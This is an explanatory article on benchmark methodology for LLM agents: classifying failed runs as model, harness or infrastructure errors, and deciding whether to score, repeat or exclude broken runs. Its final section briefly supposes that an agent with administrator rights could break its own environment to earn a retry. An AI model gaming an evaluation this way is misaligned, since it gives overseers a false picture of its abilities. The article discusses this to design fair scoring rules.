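# Separating Model, Workflow and Infrastructure Errors in LLM Benchmark Results

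## What produces a benchmark score, and where a run can fail

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Its headline number is usually a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet the rule, which people use to rank models, follow the field's progress and choose products. Many current benchmarks test agents, systems in which a model works on a task over many steps by running commands and reading the output. An agent may fail because of the model, the instructions and software around the model, the machines, or a mistake in the task. A pass rate counts all these failures the same way, so anyone who wants to know what a score means has to sort the failed attempts by cause.

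### The parts of an evaluation

Sources use different words for the same things. The terms here mostly follow Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, with "run" in place of "trial".

- A *task* is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success.
- A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task.
- The *model* is the trained network. It receives text, the *prompt*, and returns text.
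- The *harness*, or scaffold, is the program around the model. It builds the prompts, carries out the model's tool calls (requests to run a command, open a file or search) and stops the run.
- The *workflow* is everything the system's designer chose around the model: the harness, prompts, tools, retrieval of documents and order of steps.
- The *execution environment* is what the run takes place on: containers, hardware, network, time limits and the servers that host the model.
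- The *grader* turns the result into a score. It can be a set of tests, a second model or a person.
- The *transcript* is the full record of a run, with its prompts, replies, tool calls and their results.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair $(m, h)$ of model and harness. It splits the harness into three procedures: one builds the text that the model sees, one executes actions and updates the state, and one ends the run. The grader for task $x$ then gives the transcript $\tau$ a score $Y = R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, so the model and everything else in the run affect the score only through the transcript.

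Models sample their replies, so the same system can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real Python projects for an agent to fix. A pass rate computed from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Careful evaluators therefore run each task several times and average the results to estimate *pass@1*, the chance of success on a single attempt.

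### A test with few moving parts

The older kind of benchmark is a list of questions with known answers. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions. To run it, an evaluator needs a prompt template, sampling settings and a way to find the chosen letter in the reply, usually a text-matching pattern called a regular expression. The research organisation Epoch AI compared popular implementations and found that the default temperature, which sets how random the replies are, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two others and 1.0 in a fourth. Varying the prompt and temperature made no clear difference in Epoch AI's own trial, where the open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, a spread of that size could be due to chance.

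Parsing failures can distort a score more. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a regular expression found no answer in a model's reply. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the rate was 0.1% on ARC Challenge, a school science test, and 25.2% on GPQA. For the smallest EuroLLM model, it was 97.6% on ARC Challenge. Some of those replies may have contained no answer, but an evaluator who marks every unparsed reply as wrong without checking it will report a very low science score for a model that may only have a formatting problem.

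Infrastructure affects static benchmarks less than agentic ones, but it still matters. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* says that the runtime plays no part in the result of a static benchmark, while in an agentic one it is part of how the problem gets solved. This is true of the computer that runs the test, but it slightly overstates the case for the server that runs the model. When Epoch AI sent GPQA-Diamond to several companies hosting the same open models, some returned rate-limit errors and some returned empty or cut-off replies, each of which counted as a wrong answer.

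The runtime has much more influence on an agent's result. Anthropic's example is a Terminal-Bench task that requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages. This works when memory is generous, but when it is tight the container crashes during installation, before the agent writes any of the solution. Other models avoid this failure by implementing the mathematics with only the standard library. The memory limit therefore affects which strategy passes and which model looks better.

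### One run, from instruction to grade

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. A run of one task, compile-compcert, is a convenient example to follow. In it, the agent has to build the CompCert C compiler from its source code.

A benchmark score depends first on what the benchmark author supplies. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four items for each task: a plain-language instruction, a container (an isolated, preconfigured system where the work happens), a set of tests, and a reference solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth, the budget of processors, memory and time. If the tests reject a correct solution, such as a working compiler, or the budget is too small for the reference solution, the run will fail no matter how capable the model is.

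Next, the operator of the machines starts the container. Many operators use Harbor, a framework from the Terminal-Bench team. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the environment starts, the agent acts in it and leaves a transcript, a verifier runs the tests, and the framework collects the scores. The operator can change the test conditions without editing any task files. Harbor accepts separate multipliers for the time allowed to build the environment, set up the agent, do the work and grade it, and an example in its getting-started guide runs 32 attempts at once. At this stage, the container may fail to build, or the machine may be so overloaded that downloads become very slow.

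The harness then builds the first prompt from the task's instruction, its own standing instructions and a description of the tools. The workflow designer is responsible for this step. Terminus-2, Harbor's reference harness, gives the model a single tool, an interactive terminal session. Its configuration file holds workflow choices, such as the turn limit and the threshold for summarising old history, along with an infrastructure choice, the address of the server that hosts the model.

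The request then goes to that server. The model developer controls the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Whoever hosts the model controls how fast replies come, how long they can be and how many requests get through. The developer and host are often the same company for a closed model but different for an open one. An outside evaluator controls neither the weights nor the hosting.

The model's reply is a proposal, which can differ from the action the harness executes. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two. At step $t$ the harness assembles a context $c_t$, the model generates a reply $y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$, and the harness turns $y_t$ into an executed action $a_t$, or into several actions, or none. The environment responds, the harness converts the response into text, and the loop repeats. The harness can therefore distort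 either the action the model intended or the information the model receives. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch an "intent-execution gap" and gives an example in each direction. In one, the model means to change a single occurrence of a function call, and the harness silently changes every match. In the other, the harness shortens a long output and cuts out the test failure that the model needed to see. In both cases the model's next step can look foolish in the transcript but be reasonable given what the model was shown.

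The loop ends when the agent stops on its own, reaches a step limit or runs out of time, and then the tests run. Terminal-Bench tests the final state of the agent's container, while the SWE-bench evaluator extracts the agent's code changes as a patch and tests the patch. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes a typical SWE-bench setup that limits each run to 250 steps and two hours, and counts any run that exceeds the time limit as unresolved. The benchmark author wrote the tests, but they run on the operator's machines, and the grader itself can crash.

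Zhang and colleagues point out in *When Agents Fail* that a run may finish cleanly without solving its task, or end abnormally and still earn credit.

### Three kinds of error, and a timeout that could be any of them

A *model error* is a failure that occurs even though the model had the information, tools and working environment it needed. A *workflow error* comes from the prompts, tools, parsing or control logic around the model. An *infrastructure error* is a failure of the execution environment, such as a provider outage or a container that never started. Faults in the benchmark itself, such as a test that rejects a correct solution, are *task defects* and need to be handled separately. Evaluators disagree about some of the boundaries between these categories.

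In a hypothetical run on a build task with a 30-minute limit, the framework stops the agent when time runs out and runs the tests, which fail. The results file contains a timeout error and a score of 0. At least three different sequences of events could have produced that record.

The first shows a model error. The model kept issuing the same failing build command with small variations, even though the server was fast and the full error message was in view each time.

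The second case was a workflow error. The model had a sound plan, but the harness resent the whole history with every request, including pages of compiler output. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the hundredth request carries 200,000 tokens, and the run has sent about 10 million in total. Servers can reuse some of that processing, but long requests still tend to be slower, and the run reached its time limit with the build half done.

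The third case is an infrastructure error. The model and the harness both worked well, but the model server was busy, so replies that usually take 15 seconds took 45. Leaving aside the time needed to run commands, the agent got 40 replies instead of the usual 120.

Epoch AI saw occasional "doom loops", in which a model repeats part of its reply until it hits the length limit. Harnesses also differ in how much time they use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one model in two harnesses on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. One harness ran about 3.66 times faster overall and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both solved. Gupta and colleagues found in their Terminal-Bench logs that slow server replies, retries and package downloads used the same time budget as problem-solving. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates shifted with the time of day, probably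 because of traffic on the model's servers, though they did not measure this effect.

Timeouts can also be common enough to decide a score. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark, ended in a timeout. The share was 68% under the harness Claude Code and 18% under Gemini CLI, but the two harnesses ran different models, so the gap cannot be attributed to the harnesses alone. Of the timed-out runs they graded, 11.8% passed because the work was already done when time ran out. Looser limits can make such failures rare. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on model-serving software, allows 210 minutes and 350 steps, and only 42 of 1,749 attempts failed by reaching either limit.

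### Three readings of one score

The cause of a timeout matters mainly because people want different things from a score. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that people interpret the same number in three incompatible ways. A reader comparing scores from two papers treats the score as a property of the model. An analyst plotting the best score over time treats it as a sign of the field's progress. A company deciding which agent to buy treats it as a property of the deployed system. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the last interpretation is well-defined, because a model and a harness always produce a score together.

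The invented timeout shows why the same failed run can belong in one calculation and not in another. Someone evaluating the model should not count the busy server against it, and probably not the wasteful harness either. Someone buying the whole system should count both if their system will have the same harness and equally slow servers.

Real scores can differ by this much too. With reasoning effort at its maximum, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% in a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as measures of different things: how models compare through the same minimal interface, and how well a model does with the context features its provider built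 for it.

Using benchmark scores to measure AI progress has the same weakness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and the oldest part of the history. On a chart of scores over time, fixing the harness would look like a leap in AI even though the model was the same.

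Even when a score is read as a measure of a deployed system, it applies only to the system that was tested. OpenAI changed the harness to match its production setup more closely. Without such a match, the score may not carry over. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes one such failure in its title, since a model called through an API and the same model inside a chat product are different systems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that a score can be interpreted only together with the configuration that produced it.

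A score published without its configuration shows only that some system, on some machines and under some limits, passed a given share of the benchmark's tasks. Publishing the configuration identifies the system, machines and limits. To draw conclusions about the model itself, or about the field, an evaluator also needs either runs that hold the other layers fixed or a count of failures by cause.

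## Choosing the categories and drawing their boundaries

To count failures by cause, an evaluator needs a list of causes and rules for failures that could fit more than one. Researchers have published many such lists, but they draw the boundaries differently, sometimes enough to change whether the model or the system around it looks like the main problem.

### Category schemes in use

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) first classifies failures by responsibility. A failure is *agentic* when it comes from avoidable behaviour by the agent, *non-agentic* when it comes from conditions outside the agent's control, and *mixed* when both contributed materially. In the paper's example, a failed tool call is agentic if the agent invented a wrong argument, and non-agentic if the request was valid but the outside service was down. It may be mixed if the service sent back a malformed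 response and the agent never checked it. The paper also assigns each failure one of 65 specific types, a workflow stage (such as planning or execution) and a capability (such as reasoning, or "actuation", meaning carrying out actions).

Li and colleagues' agentic share includes some workflow errors as well as model errors. For example, they code a failure as agentic when an agent keeps repeating a failed call and ignores the error message, but the fixes they point to include retry limits and monitoring, which belong to the harness.

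MAST, an earlier taxonomy for multi-agent systems, has 14 failure modes. Li and colleagues summarise its groups as faults in specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verification or termination. MAST barely covers failures such as a broken service or a crashed container, and 63% of the GitHub failures that Li and colleagues collected fall under types with no MAST counterpart. But it makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, so it suits a multi-agent system whose infrastructure is already reliable.

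Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, built their classes from 142 failed benchmark runs in five domains, including airline bookings and medical records. They split each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that went wrong, because an early mistake can make later subtasks fail. In an *exploration failure*, the agent did not gather the information it needed. In an *exploitation failure*, it had the information but used it wrongly. *Resource exhaustion* means it ran out of turns or tokens. Exploration failures made up 27% to 30% of the total for each of the three OpenAI models they ran.

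This scheme is useful for finding model errors, which by definition require that the model had the information it needed. But an exploration failure can have more than one cause. In the medical benchmark, a tool returned only part of a patient's record by default, and the agents were often unaware of this. Evaluators could blame either the agent for not looking further or the tool for not indicating that the record was incomplete.

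Some schemes also allow several labels per run. *UniACE* (2026) separates bad decisions from execution-level failures, such as timeouts, and lets its classifier assign as many labels as apply. Its percentages are shares of labels, so a run with three labels counts three times, and the percentages can't be read as the share of runs affected by each cause.

### Why bug reports do not give benchmark rates

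Li and colleagues applied their scheme to 1,196 failure episodes from public GitHub issues and pull requests, where developers report and fix bugs. They classed 51.7% as agentic, 47.5% as non-agentic and 0.8% (ten episodes) as mixed. Because the sample comes from bug reports and fixes, the 47.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often infrastructure and other outside conditions cause failures in a benchmark run.

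GitHub records only the failures that someone noticed and thought worth reporting, not the total number of runs. A poor plan may leave nothing that looks like a bug, unlike a service outage, which leaves an error message. Li and colleagues also used the same scheme to code 397 failures described in research papers. Failures of external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but only 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1% respectively. They warn against using either set to measure how common these failures are.

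GitHub issues and benchmark results also count errors differently. A parser bug that ruins a thousand runs may lead to one GitHub issue, but it causes a thousand failures in a benchmark. If the evaluator fixes the bug during a trial run, it causes none. The share of infrastructure and workflow errors in a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how well the evaluator tested the setup beforehand.

The mixed class is probably tiny largely because of the method. Before labelling, Li and colleagues used a language model to split each report into episodes, each a step with a single fault, and 301 of the 467 reports yielded more than one. A malformed response and a missing check could then become two episodes, one non-agentic and one agentic, even if neither would have caused trouble without the other. Among the failures from papers, 26 of 397 (6.5%) were mixed, though a language model supplied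 some of those labels. In a benchmark the unit is a whole run, which can contain several faults, so an evaluator who finds almost no mixed failures should check whether the labelling rules allow them.

### Symptom, cause and repair

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish four things that people often run together:

- *failure events*, the individual errors that someone observed;
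- *taxonomy labels*, the names that researchers chose for groups of events;
- *latent failure modes*, the real underlying groups, which nobody observes directly and which the labels only approximate;
- *interventions*, the changes that remove failures.

The number of error categories need not match the number of repairs. For instance, giving a model a Python interpreter can remove errors that a taxonomy lists separately as arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and date calculation. A chart could show these errors as four bars, or as eight if the researcher used finer labels, when only one repair may be needed.

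Many published labels, such as "timeout" and "failed tool call", name symptoms. One category can include both agentic and non-agentic episodes. Of the 771 GitHub episodes that Li and colleagues placed under actuation during execution, 61% were non-agentic and 39% agentic. A label may also describe an event that did not cause the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that MAST's verification failures also appear often in successful runs. They argue that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished transcript.

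Another option is to label a failure by the repair that fixes it. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven harness layers, including the tool interface, context and memory, and verification, and lists typical flaws and repairs for each. This is practical for developers. The paper classified development records from 30 open-source agent projects, and about 45% of those records concerned the harness. But developers repair what they can change, and most of them cannot retrain the model, so a scheme based on repairs will tend to give harness labels to failures that started in the model.

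Song and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that collected the right handling times but miscalculated their average. When they gave the same model only the list of times, it consistently got the average right. They concluded that the surrounding text had interfered with the calculation, and fixed the problem by making the tool return the average. Because the model had the information it needed, the definition used here classifies this as a model error with a workflow repair. Song and colleagues would put more weight on the environment, which is reasonable because the model could calculate the average from the list alone. Recording the symptom, cause and repair in separate fields lets a reader see both that the model made the error and that a workflow change fixed it.

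### The single-change test

A working test for the cause of a failure is which single change, with all else held fixed, would have turned it into a pass. The failure is a workflow error if a corrected parser would have produced a pass, and an infrastructure error if a healthy server would have. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies a formal version of this test to the steps of a run. It replaces one step, reruns all the later steps, and gives the replaced step a responsibility score of 1 if at least one of $K$ replacements turns failure into success.

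Running the changed version is safer than imagining its result, but a run can also pass by chance. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated tool-use tasks, compared pairs of attempts at the same task. The outcome differed in 21.8% of pairs when the same configuration was rerun, and in 24.7% when the second attempt switched from a bare harness to an end-user one. A single pass after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change mattered, and the rule in *CausalFlow* becomes more lenient as $K$ grows. An evaluator should repeat the run several times with the change and several times without it.

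Holding everything else fixed is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a benchmark environment, using a scripted policy in place of a model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored run diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states. At a 20% failure rate, it diverged in 20 of the 24. The snapshots were identical, but they omitted the current position in the random-number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

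Even a perfect replay may not single out one cause. With two candidate changes, A and B, there are three patterns to distinguish:

| Pattern | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | pass | fail | pass |
| Either change suffices | pass | pass | pass |
| Both changes are needed | fail | fail | pass |

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studied these patterns in simulated payment systems, where faults such as lost messages cost money. In one episode, a merchant lost $28 because one message never arrived and another arrived out of order. Repairing either message would have prevented the loss, so the single-change test has two correct answers. Sharma also planted two faults in each of 70 episodes, either of which was enough to cause the loss by itself. Repairing only one fault therefore didn't prevent the loss, and a method that tried one repair at a time didn't find the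 cause in any of the 70 episodes.

The same thing happened with a real model in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026), which tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. The tests varied the template, which turns the conversation and tool list into a prompt, and the parser, which extracts calls from the reply. Replacing either one alone recovered none of 200 first requests. Replacing both recovered 196, and the official score on one part of the benchmark rose from 0.00 to 0.96 with the same weights. Someone who tried each replacement separately would have ruled out the template and the parser and blamed the model.

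The answer also depends on which changes the evaluator thinks of. Wang and Sang later applied a more permissive extractor to 100 of the original replies, and 92 of the extracted calls passed the official checker, so this one change would have been enough for most of those replies.

Sharma's remedy is to look for the smallest set of changes that together remove the failure. This method found the planted cause in every episode. When either of two changes is enough on its own, there are two such sets, and the record should list both. Sharma also divided the loss among the changes using the Shapley value, which averages each change's contribution over every possible order of making them. Two changes each get half the credit whether either one is enough or both are needed, so the Shapley value does not show how many repairs the system needs.

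These patterns may be common. In Sharma's episodes without planted faults, the effects of separate repairs did not add up to the combined effect in 27.8% of cases with an infrastructure loss. In 5.6%, every separate repair appeared useless although the faults together had an effect. The agents were simple deterministic programs and the percentages depend on the simulator, but these results give reason to doubt that only 0.8% of failures have mixed causes. A run may also have faults in sequence. When Song and colleagues changed the medical tools, GPT-4.1's exploration failures on 30 tasks fell from 10 to 0, while failures from resource exhaustion rose from 0 to 4. Some agents now found all the records but ran out of tokens reading them.

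An evaluator can classify a failure by checking which change would make the run pass. But a sufficiently good model would pass almost any solvable task, so if "use a better model" counts as a change, nearly every workflow error is also a model error. The evaluator has to restrict the test to changes that restore each part to its intended function: the server responds, the harness executes what the model wrote, the prompt includes what the task requires, and the grader accepts correct answers. If the run still fails when all of these work, the failure is a model error.

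### Hard cases

The table gives a default label for five kinds of failure that evaluators classify differently, along with the facts that should change it.

| Failure | Default label | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | Model error, if the raw reply was already malformed and the prompt gave the right format | Workflow or infrastructure error, if later software damaged a valid call or the template asked for another format |
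| Right answer that the parser rejects | Workflow error if the evaluator wrote the parser; task defect if it came with the benchmark | Model error, if the benchmark tests format and the prompt stated it clearly |
| Text lost when the context window overflows | Workflow error | Infrastructure error, if the host cut the text below the advertised limit; model error, if the text was still there and the model ignored it |
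| Instruction never given | Task defect if the task omitted it; workflow error if the harness dropped it | Model error, if the agent could have asked or looked it up |
| Unclear tool description | Workflow error | Task defect, if the benchmark supplied the tool; model error, if clear error messages explained the mistake and the model repeated it |

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) treats malformed tool calls as a shortfall in the model's capabilities. That is reasonable when the model wrote the bad call, but the transcript may not show what the model wrote. *FailureAtlas* (2026) documents a case in which a proxy, a program that relays messages between model and agent, merged several correct calls into one corrupted string. Correcting the proxy would prevent this error, and a harness that asked for one call at a time might also avoid it, but the label should be based on where the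 fault is, which is in the proxy.

A setting can sometimes prevent an error that is clearly the model's. Wang and Sang found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model called the wrong function on 22 of 100 programming problems. Turning on strict mode, which restricts replies to valid calls, reduced that to 0 and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. An evaluator comparing models could fairly classify the original failures as model errors because the model had access to the right function, while a product team might classify them as workflow errors because it had left strict mode off.

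Papers differ on how to count answers that the grader cannot recognise or read. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) counts a failure as a model error only when the problem is well posed, the reference solution is right and the model's answer is wrong. If a correct formula is rejected because its notation is unfamiliar, that is a grader error. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, marks every reply without a readable answer as incorrect, though its parser has a fallback rule and it publishes the raw replies and parse failures. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, justifies the strict approach by arguing that an exam measures correct answers, and a model has not given one if its reply can't be read.

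The strict approach can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics problems, a missing line could misalign all the answers after it. A custom parser raised GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1. Those gains of about 14 points reflect formatting, so someone interested in linguistic reasoning would want to count them. Scoring and labelling are separate decisions, though. *JMed48k* marks refusals, unreadable answers and server errors as incorrect but defines them as separate types, so a later analyst can separate the causes.

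*Lost text.* *Better Harnesses* counts failures to find and use information in a long transcript among the model's shortcomings. That is right if the information was still in the prompt, but the model could not have used information the harness had removed. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, notes that such a loss produces no error signal, and the system behaves as if the earlier instructions had never existed. To tell whether the model or the harness was at fault, the evaluator needs the exact prompt sent at that step, because the full transcript still contains the removed text.

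The model is arguably to blame when it fills its own context window, for instance by printing a huge file after a warning. The case for blaming it is weaker when the tools leave it no choice. In the customer-service benchmark that Song and colleagues used, one tool could return more than 200 cases, and the model had to write out the whole list again as input to the next tool.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists missing information in the model's input as a reasoning failure. Under the definition used here, it can be a model error only if the model had some way to get the information. In *MultiVerse*, the agent could ask the user, but in one of the four settings it guessed instead or ignored the answer in 56% of the sampled failures. *Better Harnesses* goes further and expects the model to fill gaps from general knowledge, since real instructions are often incomplete. *How Good Are Frontier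 Models at Physics?* sets a sensible limit by treating a missing assumption as the benchmark's fault if the answer depends on it and nobody could infer it unambiguously from the problem.

*Unclear tools.* Chen and colleagues count ambiguous tool descriptions as harness flaws, while *Better Harnesses* counts choosing the wrong tool as a model failure and adds that complex descriptions make this failure more common. Testing several models helps, but it may not settle which is at fault, because a description can be clear to one model and confusing to another. Gupta and colleagues found that line numbers in displayed files helped most models, but Grok had trouble separating the numbers from the text. Removing them for Grok is a sensible workflow change. Whether its earlier failures count as model errors depends on whether the evaluator expects a model to handle a format that most others can.

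### Why "model error" absorbs the unexplained failures

Classifying a failure as a model error depends partly on ruling out other causes, since the information, tools and environment must all have been in order. In practice, many evaluators look for signs of other causes and attribute the remaining failures to the model. When the logs are poor, they find fewer of these signs and attribute more failures to the model.

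*Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) describes a serving error that was recorded as model behavior. Ollama, a program for running models locally, rejected some requests with an error saying that the model did not support tools. The harness replaced the error with a generic sentence and saved it as an ordinary reply from the model. In the transcript, the model therefore appeared to have chosen not to call a tool, when it had never run. Wang and Sang describe a similar ambiguity, in which the server reports success and returns an empty list of calls both when the model declines to act and when the parser loses its call.

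If the categories leave out a cause, failures from that cause will be attributed to something else. Sharma tested a method that could change only the agent's actions. It attributed every planted infrastructure failure to the agent, and repairing the faults it identified recovered none of the money. Better logs would not have helped, because the method had no category for a lost message.

An evaluator can guard against this by requiring positive evidence for a model error, such as a transcript in which the full error message was in view and the model repeated the same command. Failures without enough evidence for any cause belong in an *undetermined* class, separate from the mixed class for failures with more than one known cause. Li and colleagues use "mixed" for both, so their ten mixed episodes may include some whose cause they could not determine.

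In a hypothetical set of 100 failures, 40 have good evidence of a model error, 40 have good evidence of another cause, and 20 have neither. Model errors then account for between 40% and 60% of the failures. Counting the undetermined failures as model errors would give 60%, and dropping them would give 50%, but both figures would be more precise than the evidence allows. Saving the model's raw replies, the exact prompts and the server's error messages would narrow the range.

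## Deciding which runs to score, repeat or exclude

Some runs break down before they produce a usable grade. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, exclude it, restart it, or resume it from where it stopped. This choice can change a published score by more than ten points. Most evaluators use different rules for different kinds of breakdown, so readers need to know which rule applied to each kind.

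### Four rules for a broken run

Counting every broken run as a failure is the simplest rule and the hardest to abuse. It suits a reader who wants to know how often the whole system delivers a result, but it is unfair to a model that ran on worse machines or with a less reliable provider. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, kept errors and timeouts in the denominator when testing a harness in which the model writes the program that controls its own next step. Many of those errors probably reflect how hard it is to write such programs, which the study was partly about, so excluding them would have made the approach look easier than it is.

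Excluding broken runs gives the right pass rate only if they would have passed as often as the rest. In *Group of Skills*, Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of giving an agent reusable instructions. They excluded runs that an API outage, a crashed environment or a logging failure had left without a valid result. On one of their benchmarks, SkillsBench, this removed 45 of 7,830 runs, too few to change the results much.

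Repeating a broken run gives every task a result, so difficult tasks keep their full weight in the average. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *EverydayBench*, which covers 77 everyday jobs such as planning trips and comparing products. If a timeout or an execution error cut an attempt short, they discarded it and ran the task again until one attempt completed. A completed attempt scored zero if its output file was missing or unreadable. However, under this rule an agent that times out on every other attempt can score the same as one that never does. That is acceptable for judging the quality of finished work, but a customer would have to pay for the discarded attempts too.

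A repeated run may also face different conditions, since websites change. Huang and colleagues reran three agents after 30 days and saw no systematic decline, so repeating seems safe on their tasks. Grading late is riskier. When they regraded a fixed set of results after 20 days, the mean score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% because the pages the agents had cited no longer supported some of their claims. If the grader crashes on a benchmark like this, the evaluator should regrade the work promptly or repeat the run.

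Continuing an interrupted run avoids repeating a lot of work. In the benchmark described in *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent has eight hours to make a scientific program run faster. The researchers continued some interrupted sessions with the history intact, but gave each continuation a new eight-hour limit instead of the time remaining. Some agents could therefore work for longer than the rules otherwise allowed. In an early set of 842 runs, 10 of the 91 continued sessions exceeded eight hours in total, although the median was 2.92 hours. For Kimi K3, the scored result on 16 of the 32 tasks came from a continuation. Continuing a run also requires restoring the session exactly, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments with saved environments showed that this is easy to get slightly wrong.

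### Coverage and the two pass rates

An evaluator who has lost runs needs three numbers. *Coverage* is the share of planned runs that received a valid score. The *scored-only pass rate* is the share of scored runs that passed, and the *all-planned pass rate* is the share of all planned runs that passed.

Suppose an evaluator plans 200 runs. Of these, 104 pass, 66 finish with a wrong result, 14 time out, and 16 are lost to infrastructure errors. The evaluator scores the timeouts as failures, which leaves 184 scored runs.

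| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 184 / 200 | 92.0% |
| All-planned pass rate | 104 / 200 | 52.0% |
| Scored-only pass rate | 104 / 184 | 56.5% |
| Highest possible rate, if all 16 lost runs had passed | 120 / 200 | 60.0% |
| Pass rate with the timeouts dropped as well | 104 / 170 | 61.2% |

The last figure is higher than the system could have scored even if every lost run had passed. It measures how often the agent is right when it finishes in time, so an evaluator who publishes it as an ordinary pass rate overstates the result.

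Let $c$ be the coverage, $s$ the scored-only pass rate, and $m$ the pass rate that the lost runs would have had. The pass rate without any losses would then be

$$cs + (1-c)m.$$

The all-planned rate sets $m$ to 0, and the scored-only rate sets it equal to $s$. If the 16 lost runs came from hard tasks that the agent solves a quarter of the time, 4 of them would have passed, and the pass rate with no lost runs would be 54.0%. The scored-only rate is then 2.5 points too high and the all-planned rate 2.0 points too low.

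Since $m$ must lie between 0 and 1, the range of possible scores is $1-c$ wide, which is 8 points here. This is the worst case, and the true score is usually well inside the range. But if two systems differ by less than 8 points, the lost runs could reverse their order.

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) used both pass rates when testing agents that carry out actions such as issuing refunds. Their main evaluation lost no runs, so the two rates were equal. In additional experiments, they scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs (99.5%). They calculated the rates for each condition from completed runs only, but counted unscored runs as unsuccessful when comparing harnesses.

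In their benchmark, a crash can also look like a success. In 175 of the 656 cases, the agent should investigate and then take no action, and an agent that has crashed takes no action either. Lin and colleagues therefore do not treat an unscored run as a refusal or as a correct decision to do nothing. Their software retries temporary connection errors a limited number of times, but it never automatically retries an action that changes something, such as a refund, presumably because the first attempt may already have gone through.

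High coverage does not mean that few runs broke. The first version of Accelerate Bench had complete coverage for the eight agents that Liu and colleagues ran three times on each of the 32 tasks, which makes 768 scored runs. But to get there they discarded 349 other runs:

- 215 ended in API failures that persisted after all retries;
- 108 ended when the infrastructure cancelled them;
- 18 hit infrastructure runtime errors;
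- 4 ended in errors of unclear origin;
- 4 had a missing or faulty verifier result.

They also excluded 65 valid runs they did not need and 13 that a continuation had replaced. They started 1,195 runs, 29% of which broke, to get 768 scores. An evaluator who repeats runs should therefore publish the number of runs started as well as the coverage.

### Whose failure is it?

Evaluators commonly score agent failures and repeat or exclude infrastructure failures. With hundreds of runs, they need a way to tell the two apart without investigating each run at length.

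*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats failures differently depending on whether they occur before or after the agent can act. Its agents repair servers, storage systems and clusters, usually within 30 minutes and with full administrator rights. If the environment fails to start or the agent fails to install, the evaluators retry without recording a score. Once the agent can act, they score the attempt whatever happens. The verifier still checks attempts that time out or exit abnormally, and an agent that cuts off a neighbouring machine loses points on the checks that need that machine. If the damage prevents the verifier from running, the attempt gets zero.

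This rule prevents an agent from getting a second attempt by breaking its environment. It also means that a genuine hardware fault during those 30 minutes counts against the agent. That seems reasonable on this benchmark, because an agent with administrator rights can cause damage that looks just like a hardware fault. The rule would be harsher on a benchmark with eight-hour runs, where an outage is much more likely to occur while the agent is working.

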